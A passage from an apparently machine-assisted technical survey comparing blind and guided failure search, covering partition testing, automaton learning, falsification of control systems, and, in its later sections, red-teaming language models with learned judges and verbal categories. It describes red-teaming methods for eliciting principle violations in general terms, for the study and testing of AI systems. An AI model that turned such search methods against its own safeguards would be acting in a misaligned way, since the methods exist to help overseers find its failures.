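| 1 in the failing half, 9 in the other | 20% |

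Splitting the tests evenly gains two percentage points. Knowing which half to favour gains over twenty, and guessing wrong loses even more.

Chen and colleagues describe a theorem by Chen and Yu showing that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are, if each group of inputs receives tests in proportion to its size. No other allocation guarantees this. The theorem assumes that the groups don't overlap, that the tester draws inputs uniformly and independently within each group (so repeats are possible), and that both methods use the same number of tests.

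The guarantee holds because a geometric mean is never larger than an ordinary average. Under random testing, the chance that all n tests pass is the average pass rate of the groups, weighted by size, raised to the power n. Under proportional allocation, the geometric mean of the same pass rates replaces the ordinary average. Proportional allocation therefore can't raise the chance of missing every failure, but it often lowers it only slightly. In programs with planted errors, a refined version of proportional allocation improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best.

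All of these allocations are blind, because the tester fixes them before seeing any results. A guided tester could start with an even split and move the remaining tests to whichever half produces a failure. But by then the search has found its first failure, so the feedback can only help find later ones.

### Isolated and clustered failures

How much can be learned about other inputs from one result depends on how the failures are arranged. Suppose a target has N possible inputs and fails on exactly one, chosen at random. In any order of testing without repeats, the failing input is equally likely to be at any position, so finding it takes (N + 1)/2 tests on average. Using feedback to choose the order doesn't change this average, because every result before the failure is a pass, and each pass rules out only the input just tested.

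Suppose a target has a million inputs in a line and fails on a thousand of them. If the failures are scattered at random, finding one doesn't help a tester locate the others, and finding them all takes about 999,000 tests on average. If the failures form one unbroken block, a random search still needs about 1,000 tests to find the first, but the tester can then work outwards from it and find the rest with about one test each, for a total of roughly 2,000.

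Structure can help a blind tester too. If the tester knows that the block is a thousand inputs wide, testing every thousandth input is certain to hit it and takes about 500 tests on average. This halves the wait for the first failure without using any feedback.

Finding another 999 failures in the same block may be of little use if they all have the same cause. Feedback is more useful when the first failure reveals something that separate clusters share. The booking assistant failed on French requests at the end of every month. Once the tester had found that rule at the end of April, they could use it to predict failures at the ends of the other eleven months.

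### The no-free-lunch theorem

The single hidden failure is a special case of the no-free-lunch theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem assumes a finite set of inputs and a finite set of possible results, and gives equal weight to every way of assigning results to inputs. Averaged over all these assignments, any two methods that never repeat a test are equally likely to produce any given sequence of results, so they find failures equally quickly.

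A target with three inputs shows why. Each input can pass or fail, so there are eight possible targets. If the first input fails, four remain possible, and the second input fails in two of them. The chance that the second input fails is still one half, as it was before the first test, so the tester has learned nothing about where to look next.

Guided search may still help on real systems, because almost all the targets in the average have no pattern. A routine that reads one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, so there are about 2^4,300,000,000 possible combinations of passes and failures. There are only about 2^8,000,000 programs of up to one megabyte, so they can produce only a tiny fraction of those combinations. A program also reuses the same instructions for many inputs, so a mistake in one instruction can affect every input that reaches it.

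The theorem doesn't imply that guided search will do better than undirected search on real systems either. A method that searches near earlier failures wastes tests if the failures lie far apart. The tester needs some reason from outside the theorem to believe that the target's failures have the kind of pattern the method exploits. The theorem also covers only the number of tests, not the extra work of choosing them.

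### Pass/fail judges and distance scores

Even when failures form a pattern, a guided search that sees only the judge's verdicts has little to guide it before the first failure, because every verdict until then is a pass. An experimenter could therefore list the tests the search would choose without running the target, by reporting "pass" after each one. Running this fixed list on the target would find the first failure at exactly the same point. The same is true of a search that makes random choices, if the experimenter uses the same random seed. For finding the first failure, any guided search that sees only passes and failures is thus equivalent to some blind search.

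This limits when the break-even rule can favour guided search. The rule assumes that m tests can raise the hit rate from p to q before any failure has occurred. Passes alone might do this by ruling out some of the tester's ideas, but a fixed list of tests would achieve the same improvement while using only the resources of blind tests. Using c times the resources per test makes sense only if each test returns more than a pass or fail, such as the text of the target's answer, a record of which parts of the program ran, or a distance score.

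Information theory measures how little a tester learns from a routine pass. An event with probability r carries −log₂(r) bits of information, where one bit is enough to halve the possibilities. If a test has a 0.1% chance of failing, a failure carries about 10 bits and a pass carries 0.0014. If a hypothesis gives a test an even chance of failing, either result carries one bit. A pass can therefore be informative to a tester with a good hypothesis. Before the first failure, though, that hypothesis has to come from the tester's prior knowledge or from something other than the pass/fail results.

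A distance score can greatly reduce the number of tests needed to find a failure. For example, a target might have 20 on/off switches and fail at only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. With a pass/fail judge, the search takes about 524,000 tests on average. If the judge also reports how many switches differ from the failing combination, the tester can flip the switches one at a time and keep each flip that lowers this score. This finds the failure in at most 21 tests, one for the starting combination and one for each switch.

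A misleading score can be worse than none. If the score instead falls as the switches approach some other, harmless combination, the same method gets stuck there, whereas a blind search would eventually find the failure. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to scores as well as to verdicts, so a score doesn't help on average across all possible ways of assigning scores to inputs. It helps only if changes that lower the score tend to bring the target closer to failing.

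### Which counterexamples help

Some counterexamples may be more useful than others. Programmers often prefer to debug a short failing input, or one that closely resembles an input that works. In 2014, Jha and Seshia examined whether such counterexamples would let a synthesizer find programs that it otherwise could not.

In one model, a learner tries to identify an unknown set of whole numbers that represents the correct behaviours of a program. It receives members of the set one at a time and revises its guess after each. A verifier checks each guess and can return a counterexample, a number that the guess wrongly includes. The learner has limited memory, so it can't store every example. There are infinitely many possible sets, so it may never settle on the right one.

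A minimal counterexample is the smallest number that the guess wrongly includes. Jha and Seshia proved that a learner can succeed with minimal counterexamples exactly when it can succeed with arbitrary ones. With an ordinary verifier, the learner can find the smallest counterexample itself by submitting each number in its guess as a separate guess, from smallest to largest, until the verifier rejects one.

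A history-bounded counterexample must be smaller than some correct number the learner has already seen. This restriction is meant to keep the counterexample close to a known correct case, but it makes some problems impossible to solve. Suppose the unknown set contains every number below some limit. Any number the learner wrongly includes is then larger than every correct number, so the verifier can never return it. With arbitrary counterexamples, the learner can find the limit by raising its guess by one each time until the verifier returns a counterexample.

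The restriction also makes some other problems solvable, because the learner can get information from the lack of a counterexample. If it submits a number it knows is wrong and the verifier returns no counterexample, no correct number seen so far is larger. The learner can therefore find how far its earlier examples extended, then check all the smaller numbers to recover the ones it has forgotten. An ordinary verifier returns a counterexample for every wrong number, so the learner can't infer this. Neither kind of counterexample is therefore stronger than the other for a learner with limited memory. In 2015, Jha and Seshia showed that this advantage disappears when the learner has unlimited memory. History-bounded counterexamples are then strictly weaker than arbitrary ones, while minimal and arbitrary ones are still equally powerful.

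These theorems concern whether the learner ever succeeds, not how quickly. The 2014 paper leaves open whether minimal counterexamples let a learner succeed with fewer of them. Finding the smallest counterexample by submitting numbers in turn could take a huge number of queries, so a tester who can make only a few might still gain a lot from being given it directly.

For problems with a finite number of possible answers, the 2015 paper shows that the number of counterexamples needed is at least the teaching dimension, which is the number of labelled examples a helpful teacher needs to single out the correct answer in the hardest case. Suppose a target either works on all N inputs or fails on exactly one. Proving that it works everywhere takes a pass on every input, so the teaching dimension is N. If the target fails on every input above some threshold, two examples are enough: the last input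 that passes and the first that fails. Counterexamples can save a lot of work in the second case but very little in the first.

### Learning an automaton

An automaton is a machine with a finite number of states that moves from one to another as it reads its input. The main result of *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) is that a learner can identify an automaton efficiently if it can ask the two kinds of question in the model-learning set-up described earlier. The learner can ask for the target's output on one input sequence (a membership query) or ask the teacher whether its current model is correct (an equivalence query). The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

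Take a machine with one button that jams on every third press. The learner's first model has a single state and never jams. The teacher returns a counterexample: three presses. The learner then tests what happens after different numbers of presses:

| Presses so far | One more press | Two more presses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | works | works |
| 1 | works | jams on the second |
| 2 | jams | works on the second |
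| 3 | works | works |

The first three rows all differ, so the machine must have at least three states. The fourth row matches the first, so the learner treats three presses as a return to the starting state. The new model has three states in a loop and correctly predicts jams on the sixth press, the ninth and so on. In general, each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so a learner that starts with a one-state model needs at most n − 1 counterexamples to learn a machine with n states.

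The learner needs both membership queries, which let it choose its own tests, and equivalence queries, which return counterexamples to wrong models. Membership queries alone can never confirm a model, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of tests. With equivalence queries alone, the learner could propose every automaton in turn until it reached the right one, but this can take far too long. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* cites a proof that no method using only equivalence queries can learn every such automaton in polynomial time.

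Angluin's algorithm learns a six-digit combination lock quickly only because the teacher reveals the code as a counterexample. The lock needs only eight states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six, and one for a wrong entry. But a learner that has to find the code by trying combinations needs about half a million tests on average, as in the earlier case of a single hidden failure. A failure can therefore be hard to find even when the target has a very simple structure.

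A tester of a real system has no such teacher, but can replace each equivalence query with a batch of random tests. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares the two approaches. If every test in a batch agrees with the model, the tester accepts the model. Otherwise, the learner revises it. To be 95% confident that the final model is wrong on at most 0.1% of inputs, the tester needs about 3,700 tests in the first batch and about 9,900 in the tenth. The batches grow because each one adds another chance of accepting a bad model, and the total risk must stay below 5%.

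Counterexample-guided learning thus relies on undirected search to find its counterexamples, which takes about as much effort as before. The guarantee also falls short when failures are rare. If the target fails on 0.1% of inputs, a model that is wrong on exactly those inputs meets the standard but predicts none of the failures.

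## Experiments where the requirement is a formula

Engineers usually test a control system, such as the software that changes a car's gears, on a simulation of the machine it will control. The simulation produces signals, which are quantities that change over time, and engineers can write a requirement on a signal as a formula. The formula can be used both to check whether a test violates the requirement and to compute a distance score, which measures how close the test came to a violation. Guided search therefore has more information here than on most other targets.

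### From a formula to a score

The formulas belong to signal temporal logic, a language for describing how signals behave over a stretch of time. In this language, the satellite's requirement is

□[0, 24 h] (error < 2),

where the box means "at every moment in the interval". Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, set out the standard rules for turning such a formula into a number. The rule for "or" follows from those for "not" and "and".

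| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| v < d | d − v |
| not A | the score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | the smallest score of A in the interval |
| eventually A | the largest score of A in the interval |

For the satellite, these rules give the same score as before, 2 minus the largest error of the day. They are more useful for longer formulas, where a good score is hard to guess. A program can apply them, and a negative result always means the run broke the requirement.

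One benchmark in Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, is a simulated car with an automatic transmission. If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for the whole run, then the car must stay below a speed of 50 for the first 8 time units. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so the score is the larger of two numbers: the engine's peak minus 3,000, and 50 minus the car's top speed in the first 8 units. Three invented runs show how this works:

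| Engine's peak | Car's top speed | The two numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 45 | 200 and 5 | 200 |
| 3,200 | 55 | 200 and −5 | 200 |
| 2,990 | 55 | −10 and −5 | −5 (failure) |

The second run is closer to a failure than the first, because the car is already going too fast, but both runs score 200. The engine's number is so much larger than the car's that it alone determines the score. A search steered by this score would lower the engine speed first, and the score would not reflect the car's speed until the engine was almost down to 3,000. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) points out that score-steered searches can do much worse on requirements with several parts, and that some researchers have built special methods to split them up.

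A formula can also produce a score with only a few possible values, which is hardly better than a pass/fail result. Peltomäki and Porres left one well-known benchmark out of their study for this reason.

### Searching a surrogate and refitting it

Menghi and colleagues call their surrogate loop ARIsTEO. It starts by running the target once on a random input and fitting an equation, the surrogate, that predicts the next output from recent inputs and outputs. One simulated day of the satellite provides about 2.8 million time steps for the fit. In each round, ARIsTEO searches for an input that makes the surrogate fail, which can take hundreds of fast runs, and then runs the target on that input. If the target passes, ARIsTEO adds that run to the data and refits the equation. Refitting changes the numbers in the equation but not its form, which the engineer chooses at the start.

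Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-TaLiRo, an established tool that runs a score-guided search directly on the target. Because both tools are guided, the comparison measures what the surrogate loop adds, not whether guidance beats random testing.

They estimated that a full comparison on the satellite would take about 50 years of computing. They therefore used five public models that run quickly and limited both tools as if the models were slow. On the satellite, one S-TaLiRo test took about 2.3 hours and one round of ARIsTEO took about 2.7 hours, with a longer first round. ARIsTEO accordingly got between 5 and 15 rounds on the public models, and S-TaLiRo got between 7 and 19 tests. They repeated each of the six pairings 100 times. The table gives the lowest and highest share of repetitions in which each tool found a failure:

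| Public model | ARIsTEO | S-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | 85–100% | 4–13% |
| Fuel control | 100% | 73–95% |
| Health care | 13–40% | 4–21% |
| Smart home (two models) | 0–13% | 2–10% |

On average, ARIsTEO found a failure in 47.8% of repetitions and S-TaLiRo in 23.8%, so ARIsTEO succeeded about twice as often. The paper reports 24% more violations, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. The whole advantage comes from the first three models. Menghi and colleagues suggest that the two smart-home models are harder to approximate because they have more outputs and shorter runs.

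The paper also reports that ARIsTEO found violations in 31% less time, but its overall averages, about 19 hours and 25 hours, give a saving of roughly a quarter. Because the public models run quickly, Menghi and colleagues calculated these hours from the number of rounds and the timings on the satellite rather than measuring them directly.

The result is hard to generalise for three reasons. S-TaLiRo had at most 19 tests, and a search that improves its input step by step can't get far in 19 steps. Menghi and colleagues also chose the form of their equation by trying 35 versions on the five models they then used for the comparison, which probably favoured ARIsTEO. Finally, ARIsTEO's success rate on the health-care model fell from 40% with 13 rounds to 13% with 15 rounds, below S-TaLiRo's 21%. Extra rounds should not make a search less successful, and a drop this large is unlikely to be due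 to chance with 100 repetitions.

On the satellite itself, Menghi and colleagues tested three versions of the requirement, each with two ranges of input. ARIsTEO found a failure in all six cases, in about four hours each. S-TaLiRo found none in four hours on the two strictest versions, but two of its tests take longer than that, so it had almost no chance to use feedback.

ARIsTEO also found every one of these failures in its first round, without encountering a spurious counterexample, so it never refitted the surrogate. The satellite results therefore support searching a surrogate, but they provide no evidence for counterexample-guided refinement. Measuring the effect of refinement would require comparing ARIsTEO with a version that fits its surrogate only once, and none of the paper's four research questions covers this comparison.

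### A trained test generator against random sampling

Peltomäki and Porres compared guided tests with random ones. Their method, WOGAN, trains one neural network to generate test inputs and another to predict an input's score without running the target. The first 75 tests are random. After that, the generator produces candidate inputs, the predictor screens out those with high predicted scores, and the target runs the one that remains. WOGAN retrains both networks on the results after every three tests. It trains the generator on the lowest-scoring half of the tests at first and on the lowest-scoring tenth by the end.

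Training took 1,500 runs of the target on most benchmarks and 300 on those that test how well a car follows a road. Peltomäki and Porres then drew a new set of 1,500 or 300 tests from the trained generator and compared it with an equally large set of uniform random tests. They repeated this 50 times on most benchmarks. These are some of the shares of repetitions with at least one failure:

| Benchmark | Tests per set | Random | WOGAN |
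|---|---|---|---|
| Car below 50 if the engine stays below 3,000 | 1,500 | 74% | 100% |
| Simplified road, 5 curve settings | 300 | 22% | 88% |
| Simplified road, 7 curve settings | 300 | 64% | 100% |
| Fuel control | 1,500 | 90% | 42% |
| F-16 jet avoids the ground | 1,500 | 6% | 0% |
| Car always below 120 | 1,500 | 0% | 0% |

WOGAN had the higher rate on six of the 16 benchmarks, random testing had the higher rate on two, and they tied on eight. In six of the ties, both methods always found a failure.

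The selection of benchmarks affects this count. Peltomäki and Porres left out competition benchmarks on which 75 random tests usually found a failure, and two that almost no tool could solve. On the simplified road, where WOGAN had its largest advantage, they set the permitted distance from the road so that random search would rarely succeed. The results therefore provide little evidence about targets that fail often, where the break-even rule favours blind search anyway.

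The table also leaves out the runs used for training. If random testing had the same total of 3,000 runs on the first benchmark, its chance of finding a failure would rise from 74% to 1 − 0.26², or 93%. With 600 runs on the first road benchmark, it would rise from 22% to 39%, still far below WOGAN's 88%. This correction puts WOGAN at a slight disadvantage, since its training runs may also have found failures.

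WOGAN's advantage looks much larger when measured by the number of different failing inputs, but this number is closer to a count of failing runs than to a count of kinds of failure. On a version of the engine benchmark with a speed limit of 35 for the first 4 time units, a set of WOGAN tests contained about 451 different failing inputs on average, and a random set contained about 4. The inputs have 12 settings, and two inputs count as different if any one setting differs by more than a few per cent of its range. Almost any two inputs meet this standard, so all 451 could have the same cause.

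The method clearly lost on fuel control, where the requirement limits how far the fuel mixture may stray after a sudden change of throttle. Peltomäki and Porres traced the problem to the predictor, which was inaccurate for the inputs that matter most, those whose true score is close to zero. When they used the generator without the screening, the success rate rose from 42% to 96%, slightly above random testing's 90%. The generator had learned where failures were likely, but the predictor was rejecting its best inputs.

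Peltomäki and Porres also tested which parts of the feedback mattered. In one variant, the generator learned from a random selection of earlier tests instead of the lowest-scoring ones. In another, the predictor gave random scores. They judged these variants by how low the resulting tests scored, without screening, on 13 benchmarks. The first variant did worse than the full method on seven benchmarks and the second did worse on three. Neither did better on any. They did not run a no-feedback control, with both kinds of feedback switched off, but they expect that WOGAN would then do about as well as random testing.

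Whether the feedback is worth the extra time depends on how long each test takes. On the simplified road with five settings, WOGAN took about 25 seconds to train and another 3.5 to generate and run 300 tests, while 300 random tests took less than one second. In the same 29 seconds, a random tester could run about 32 sets of 300 tests and would almost certainly find a failure. Random testing is therefore more effective per second on this benchmark, even though WOGAN has its biggest advantage per test there. On a realistic driving simulator, where one test takes about 30 seconds, WOGAN spent most of its time running tests, so the extra work mattered much less, but both methods always found failures.

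### Rare failures in competition benchmarks

Many of these benchmarks come from ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition in which developers run their testing tools on a shared set of requirements. They repeat each search ten times, with up to 1,500 runs of the target each time, and report how often the search finds a failure and how many runs it needs. These results can be compared with the random tests that Peltomäki and Porres ran on the same benchmarks.

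The contrast is clearest for the requirement that the car stays below 120. Peltomäki and Porres ran 50 sets of 1,500 random tests, 75,000 in total, without finding a failure. By the formula for a series of passes, the failure rate for random inputs is almost certainly below 0.004%, so 1,500 random tests have at most a 6% chance of finding a failure. In the 2023 competition, four of the seven tools found a failure in all ten of their searches, a fifth in eight and a sixth in two.

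ARIsTEO never succeeded. WOGAN also failed on this benchmark, as the table above shows. Guided search can thus find failures that random testing would almost never reach, but only with a method that suits the target. The developers know the competition's benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them, so a tool that succeeds in all ten searches here may do worse on a target its developers haven't seen.

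Kundu and colleagues compare their own tool, FlexiFal, with the results of the 2024 competition. FlexiFal has two methods, which use different kinds of surrogate. The better one uses a decision tree and works much like Alhazen:

1. Run the target on a batch of random inputs and calculate the score of each run.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the score from the input.
3. Find the branch of the tree with the lowest predicted score, and read off the conditions that lead to it, such as "the first angle is above 7.5 and the second is above 5.4".
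4. Run random tests that meet those conditions. If too few of them fail, add the results to the data and fit the tree again.

The tree found failures in 33 of 37 test cases, and in 32 of these it succeeded in all ten attempts. Kundu and colleagues allowed only one refit, so most of this success must come from the first batch of random runs and the scores.

One of the 33 cases is the F-16 benchmark, in which an automatic system has to keep a jet from hitting the ground. FlexiFal needed about 372 runs on average to find a failure. The 75,000 random runs by Peltomäki and Porres produced three failures, or one in 25,000. If the two studies used the same range of starting positions, as the shared benchmark suggests, FlexiFal needed about one run for every 67 random ones. Its count leaves out the runs that Kundu and colleagues used to choose the size of the first batch by trial and error, but the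 gap is too wide for several such rounds to close.

With the jet, too, further failures were much easier to find than the first. FlexiFal needed 400 runs to find one failure and 500 to find 50. Once the tree finds a region where the jet crashes, about half the tests in that region fail. These failures come from at most a few neighbouring branches, so they may well have a single cause.

FlexiFal generally needed more runs than its competitors. A tool called FReaK found failures in several car benchmarks with fewer than five runs on average, while FlexiFal needed between 50 and 240. But FReaK found no failure in the F-16 benchmark or in one of the fuel-control benchmarks, and FlexiFal found failures in both. As in the 2023 results, no guided method was best on every target.

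FlexiFal's other method uses a neural network as the surrogate and found failures in only 14 of the 37 cases. It could not attempt 13 because it handles only simple requirements, of the form "the system never enters this region". It also treats spurious counterexamples differently from ARIsTEO. When the network predicts a failure that does not occur, the method excludes only that input from the search and leaves the network unchanged, so its predictions for other inputs stay the same.

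The neural network also needs a great deal of data. Kundu and colleagues trained it on millions of recorded time steps, which took up to 4.3 hours for one target, and left this time out of their results. On a model of two connected water tanks, the search alone took 2 to 4 seconds with the faster of its two search tools. The decision tree took 2 to 7 seconds on the same tasks, including data collection and fitting. Kundu and colleagues argue that a trained network can be used for many requirements, which spreads the training time over all of them. This is reasonable if a team has dozens of requirements to check rather than one.

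### A learned driver among obstacles

Elimelech and colleagues tested a neural network controller that had learned by trial and error to steer a simulated car along a winding track, using images from a sensor on the front. The tester places three round obstacles on the track and looks for an arrangement that makes the car crash. The usual score from temporal logic is not well defined here, so the researchers used the car's smallest distance from a collision during the run.

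The researchers compared eight searches, each repeated 20 times. Genetic search keeps a small group of arrangements and creates new ones by combining and altering those with the best scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested arrangements and uses the predictions to choose the next test. The researchers' own method builds a tree in which each new arrangement is a modified copy of an earlier one.

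The tree saves work in a way that has nothing to do with the score. If the tester moves an obstacle near the end of the track, the car drives exactly as before until its sensor can detect the change. The simulation can therefore start from that point instead of from the beginning. The table shows the average effort up to the first crash, with the number of times the simulation had to call the controller as the measure of computing cost:

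| Search | Uses the distance score | Arrangements tested | Controller calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | No | 182 | 11,564 |
| Genetic search | Yes | 194 | 10,030 |
| Bayesian optimisation | Yes | 123 | 7,901 |
| Tree, next branch chosen at random | No | 134 | 6,537 |
| Tree, lowest score first | Yes | 116 | 5,503 |
| Tree, mostly lowest score, some exploration | Yes | 89 | 4,524 |

The best method needed 61% fewer controller calls than uniform sampling, but most of this reduction didn't come from feedback. The tree with random choices, which ignores the score, cut the calls from 11,564 to 6,537, about 70% of the total reduction. It is close to a no-feedback control for the tree below it, because the two modify the arrangements in the same way. Choosing the lowest score first cut another 16%. The last version also uses measures of how much two arrangements and two journeys differ,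 so its further gain comes from both feedback and knowledge about the track.

The average numbers of arrangements are also less certain than they look. With uniform sampling, the number of tests up to the first failure has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the average of 182 over twenty repetitions has a standard error of about 41. The differences from genetic search and Bayesian optimisation could easily be due to chance. The difference between 182 and 89 is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the experiment covered only one car on one track.

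Genetic search used the score and still tested slightly more arrangements than uniform sampling. Bayesian optimisation did better, but Elimelech and colleagues ran it with default settings and had to describe the obstacles' positions differently to make it work. Specialists in either method might have got better results with it.

### What the simulated targets have in common

The driver in the last experiment is a learned system, and nobody could write down how it decides to steer. The tester didn't need to know, because it is easy to define a crash and to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. Whether guided search works depends much more on whether the requirement can be turned into a number than on whether the target is a neural network.

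The form of the inputs also made searching easier. Every test in these studies was a set of numbers, each with a known range, describing things such as throttle positions, curves or obstacle locations. Peltomäki and Porres used between 3 and 40 numbers per test. A search can change one number slightly, which should change the target's behavior only slightly, and a decision tree can divide the ranges into regions. Peltomäki and Porres, like Kundu and colleagues, also assume that the same input always produces the same run, so one repetition is enough to confirm a failure.

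A language model that gives medical advice meets none of these conditions. Its input is free text, changing one word can alter the whole answer, and the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Above all, no formula defines bad advice, so nothing measures how close a good answer came to being harmful.

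## What is lost when behaviour has no formal description

A tester can still run a loop on the medical assistant that resembles abstraction refinement. The tester writes down what counts as bad advice, has a model grade the answers, describes in words the questions that seem to cause trouble, and rewrites the description when a test contradicts it. Each part of this loop has a counterpart in the formal method, where it comes with a guarantee:

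| Formal part | What it guarantees | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement written as a formula | Every run either passes or fails | A written specification and a fallible judge |
| Distance score | A lower score means the run is closer to failing | A graded rating |
| Simplified model | Every state of the design belongs to exactly one group | A description in words |
| Check for spurious counterexamples | One check settles whether a predicted failure is real | Repeated runs |
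| Refinement step | The same false alarm cannot return | A guess at the cause |
| End point | The search ends with a real failure or a proof | An exhausted budget |

### Written specifications

The formula "error < 2" can be used to classify every possible run of the satellite as a pass or a failure, including runs that nobody imagined when writing it. A rule written in ordinary language can't be applied this way. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searched for questions that lead language models to break 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." People who agree on that principle can still disagree about whether a particular joke is sexist.

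In an example from Wan and colleagues, a model asked for fake news writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that it is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counts this as a failure. Safety classifiers and model judges may or may not count it as one, depending on whether their criteria cover misinformation, and a person may decide that the headline could not plausibly harm anyone. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and 18 left the definition to the model that served as judge.

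In formal verification, the requirement stays fixed while the simplified model changes. Wan and colleagues wrote the guideline for their human labels after a pilot round and sensibly fixed it before the main labelling. Its standard varies by topic. For weapons, a set of steps counts as a failure even if the steps would not work, while fake news counts only if it could do harm. But a tester who is still working out what counts as a failure can respond to a surprising result by revising either the hypothesis or the definition, and the result alone doesn't show which is wrong.

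### Graded ratings

Menghi and colleagues set three conditions for a distance score. It must be negative when the run breaks the requirement and zero or positive when the run meets it, and its size must reflect how far the run is from the opposite verdict. Scores derived from temporal logic meet these conditions by construction.

A learned rating can fail the first two. Rahn and colleagues had a model pick which of two answers violated a principle more, then trained a scoring model on these choices. They used the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that the first answer is judged worse is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give 88%, and so do scores of 13 and 11. Since only the difference matters, no score marks the line between a pass and a failure, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. Scores for different principles can't be compared either. On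 one target, the best category for one principle scored 11.7 and the best for another scored 3.2, but that doesn't mean the target breaks the first principle more badly.

The third condition is harder to meet. One judge that Wan and colleagues tested rated responses from 0 to 10, but its scores clustered at the two ends, so they would guide a search little better than pass/fail verdicts. Even a judge that used the whole scale would measure how bad an answer is, not how close the question is to one that gets a bad answer. Two questions can both get harmless answers that score 0, even though a small rewording of one would produce dangerous advice and no rewording of the other would. With the satellite, a slightly different temperature usually produces a slightly different error, so the search can follow the trend.

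### Categories in words

Clarke and colleagues merge values that satisfy the same conditions in the program. In one of their examples, a program has two variables, x and y, which can each be 0, 1 or 2. The program checks only whether x = y, whether x < y and whether y = 2, so the nine combinations fall into five groups. For example, (0,0) and (1,1) belong together because both satisfy x = y and neither satisfies the other two conditions. A computer can assign every combination to its group unambiguously.

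Rahn and colleagues describe categories in plain sentences, such as "The query asks about a red object. The query contains a spelling mistake." One of their examples for this category is a misspelt Spanish question about where to buy an apple. Many apples are green, so another reader might exclude that question. In their method, a second language model writes the questions for each category, so the category is in effect whatever that model writes from the description. If the model never writes about green apples, the search won't find failures there. If it writes questions that don't fit the description, the tester will attribute any resulting failures to the wrong kind of question.

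A vague category also makes a hypothesis hard to refute. When a question in the category gets a good answer, a tester who likes the hypothesis can decide that the question never belonged there. The same problem arises in *The Counterexample Game* (2026), where one model instance invents a case that the current definition of a concept would misclassify, and another repairs the definition. Raters then have to judge whether each case was a valid counterexample, a step that has no equivalent in the program with x and y.

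The larger loss is that a tester who finds no failures can't conclude that there are none. In abstraction refinement, a requirement that holds in the simplified model also holds in the design. Verbal descriptions don't give this guarantee, because users can always ask something that none of the descriptions covers.

### One failure in twenty runs

To check a predicted failure, Clarke and colleagues follow it step by step and keep track of which real states are still possible. If none are left, the prediction was false. This works even for predictions that go on forever, because they proved that if the smallest group in a loop contains n states, going round the loop n + 1 times is enough. The traffic light's false trace repeats "go" endlessly, and "go" contains two states, so three steps are enough. The light can only be green at the first step and yellow at the second, and no state is possible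 at the third. Menghi and colleagues check a prediction by running the target once.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one run reveals much less than it would for a deterministic system. Suppose a question gets one bad answer in twenty runs. If the model must never give such an answer, it has failed. If bad answers are allowed up to 1% of the time, the result doesn't show whether the model meets the requirement, because a model with a true rate of exactly 1% has an 18% chance of giving at least one bad answer in twenty runs. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 25%.

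Passes become even less informative. If the true failure rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that the next twenty runs will all pass. A tester needs 59 passes in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, and can't dismiss the predicted failure as spurious until then.

This affects refinement most. The guided tester of the booking assistant changed the language in one test and the dates in another, and learned something from each pass because the assistant always failed on French stays that crossed a month's end. If it failed on only one such request in twenty, both changed requests would pass at least 95% of the time whether or not the change mattered, and the tester would need about 59 runs of each instead of one. Fixing the random seed would make the assistant's behaviour repeatable, but each test would then show only one of the many answers users might receive.

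### A search misled by noise

A study from outside AI testing illustrates how noise can affect a search that narrows in on its best result. Bravo-Abad (2026), in *CADAQUES*, tested three strategies for finding the temperature at which a simulated magnet loses its magnetic order. Theory gives the exact answer for an infinitely large magnet, about 2.269 in the simulation's units. Each strategy chose temperatures between 1.5 and 3.5 and received a noisy reading for each one, which tends to be highest near the correct temperature. After ten seconds, enough for 127 to 173 readings, each strategy's answer was the temperature with its highest reading.

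One strategy chose temperatures at random. The second, a local search, tried temperatures near the best reading so far, in smaller and smaller steps. The third, a planner, fitted a statistical curve to the readings and chose the temperature with the largest expected improvement on the best so far. Over ten repetitions, the median errors were 0.069 for random search, 0.425 for the local search and 0.086 for the planner. The local search ended with an error of at least 0.6 in five repetitions, and the planner did so in three. Random search had an error above 0.3 only once.

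No difference between any two strategies was statistically significant, so the experiment did not show that either concentrating strategy is better or worse than random search. It gives stronger evidence about how the concentrating strategies go wrong. Sometimes a reading far from the right temperature was very high by chance. Both strategies treated it as the best result so far and took more readings around it, which Bravo-Abad calls incumbent capture. Random search can also pick a false peak as its final answer, but a false peak doesn't change where it looks next.

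In a second experiment, a two-phase strategy spent half its time on quick, rough readings across the whole range, then took slower, more accurate readings within 0.25 of the best rough one. Its error was below 0.1 in all ten repetitions, whereas random search using only slow readings had an error above 0.3 in four repetitions. However, random search using only quick readings had almost the same median error as the two-phase strategy (0.068 against 0.067), so covering the whole range seems to have mattered more than narrowing the search.

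Bravo-Abad warns that the task has only one dimension, that the planner was a minimal version with no protection against noise, and that measuring the apparent peaks again might have changed the ranking of the strategies. Random search covers one dimension easily but would cover the space of possible questions to a chatbot far less well. The ranking may therefore not carry over to language models, but the risk of being misled by a lucky score does. One of the two methods that Rahn and colleagues use builds its next category from the five highest-scoring questions found so far. Each question is scored on a single answer, so one that scored high by luck stays in the set until five others beat it.

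### Guesses at the cause

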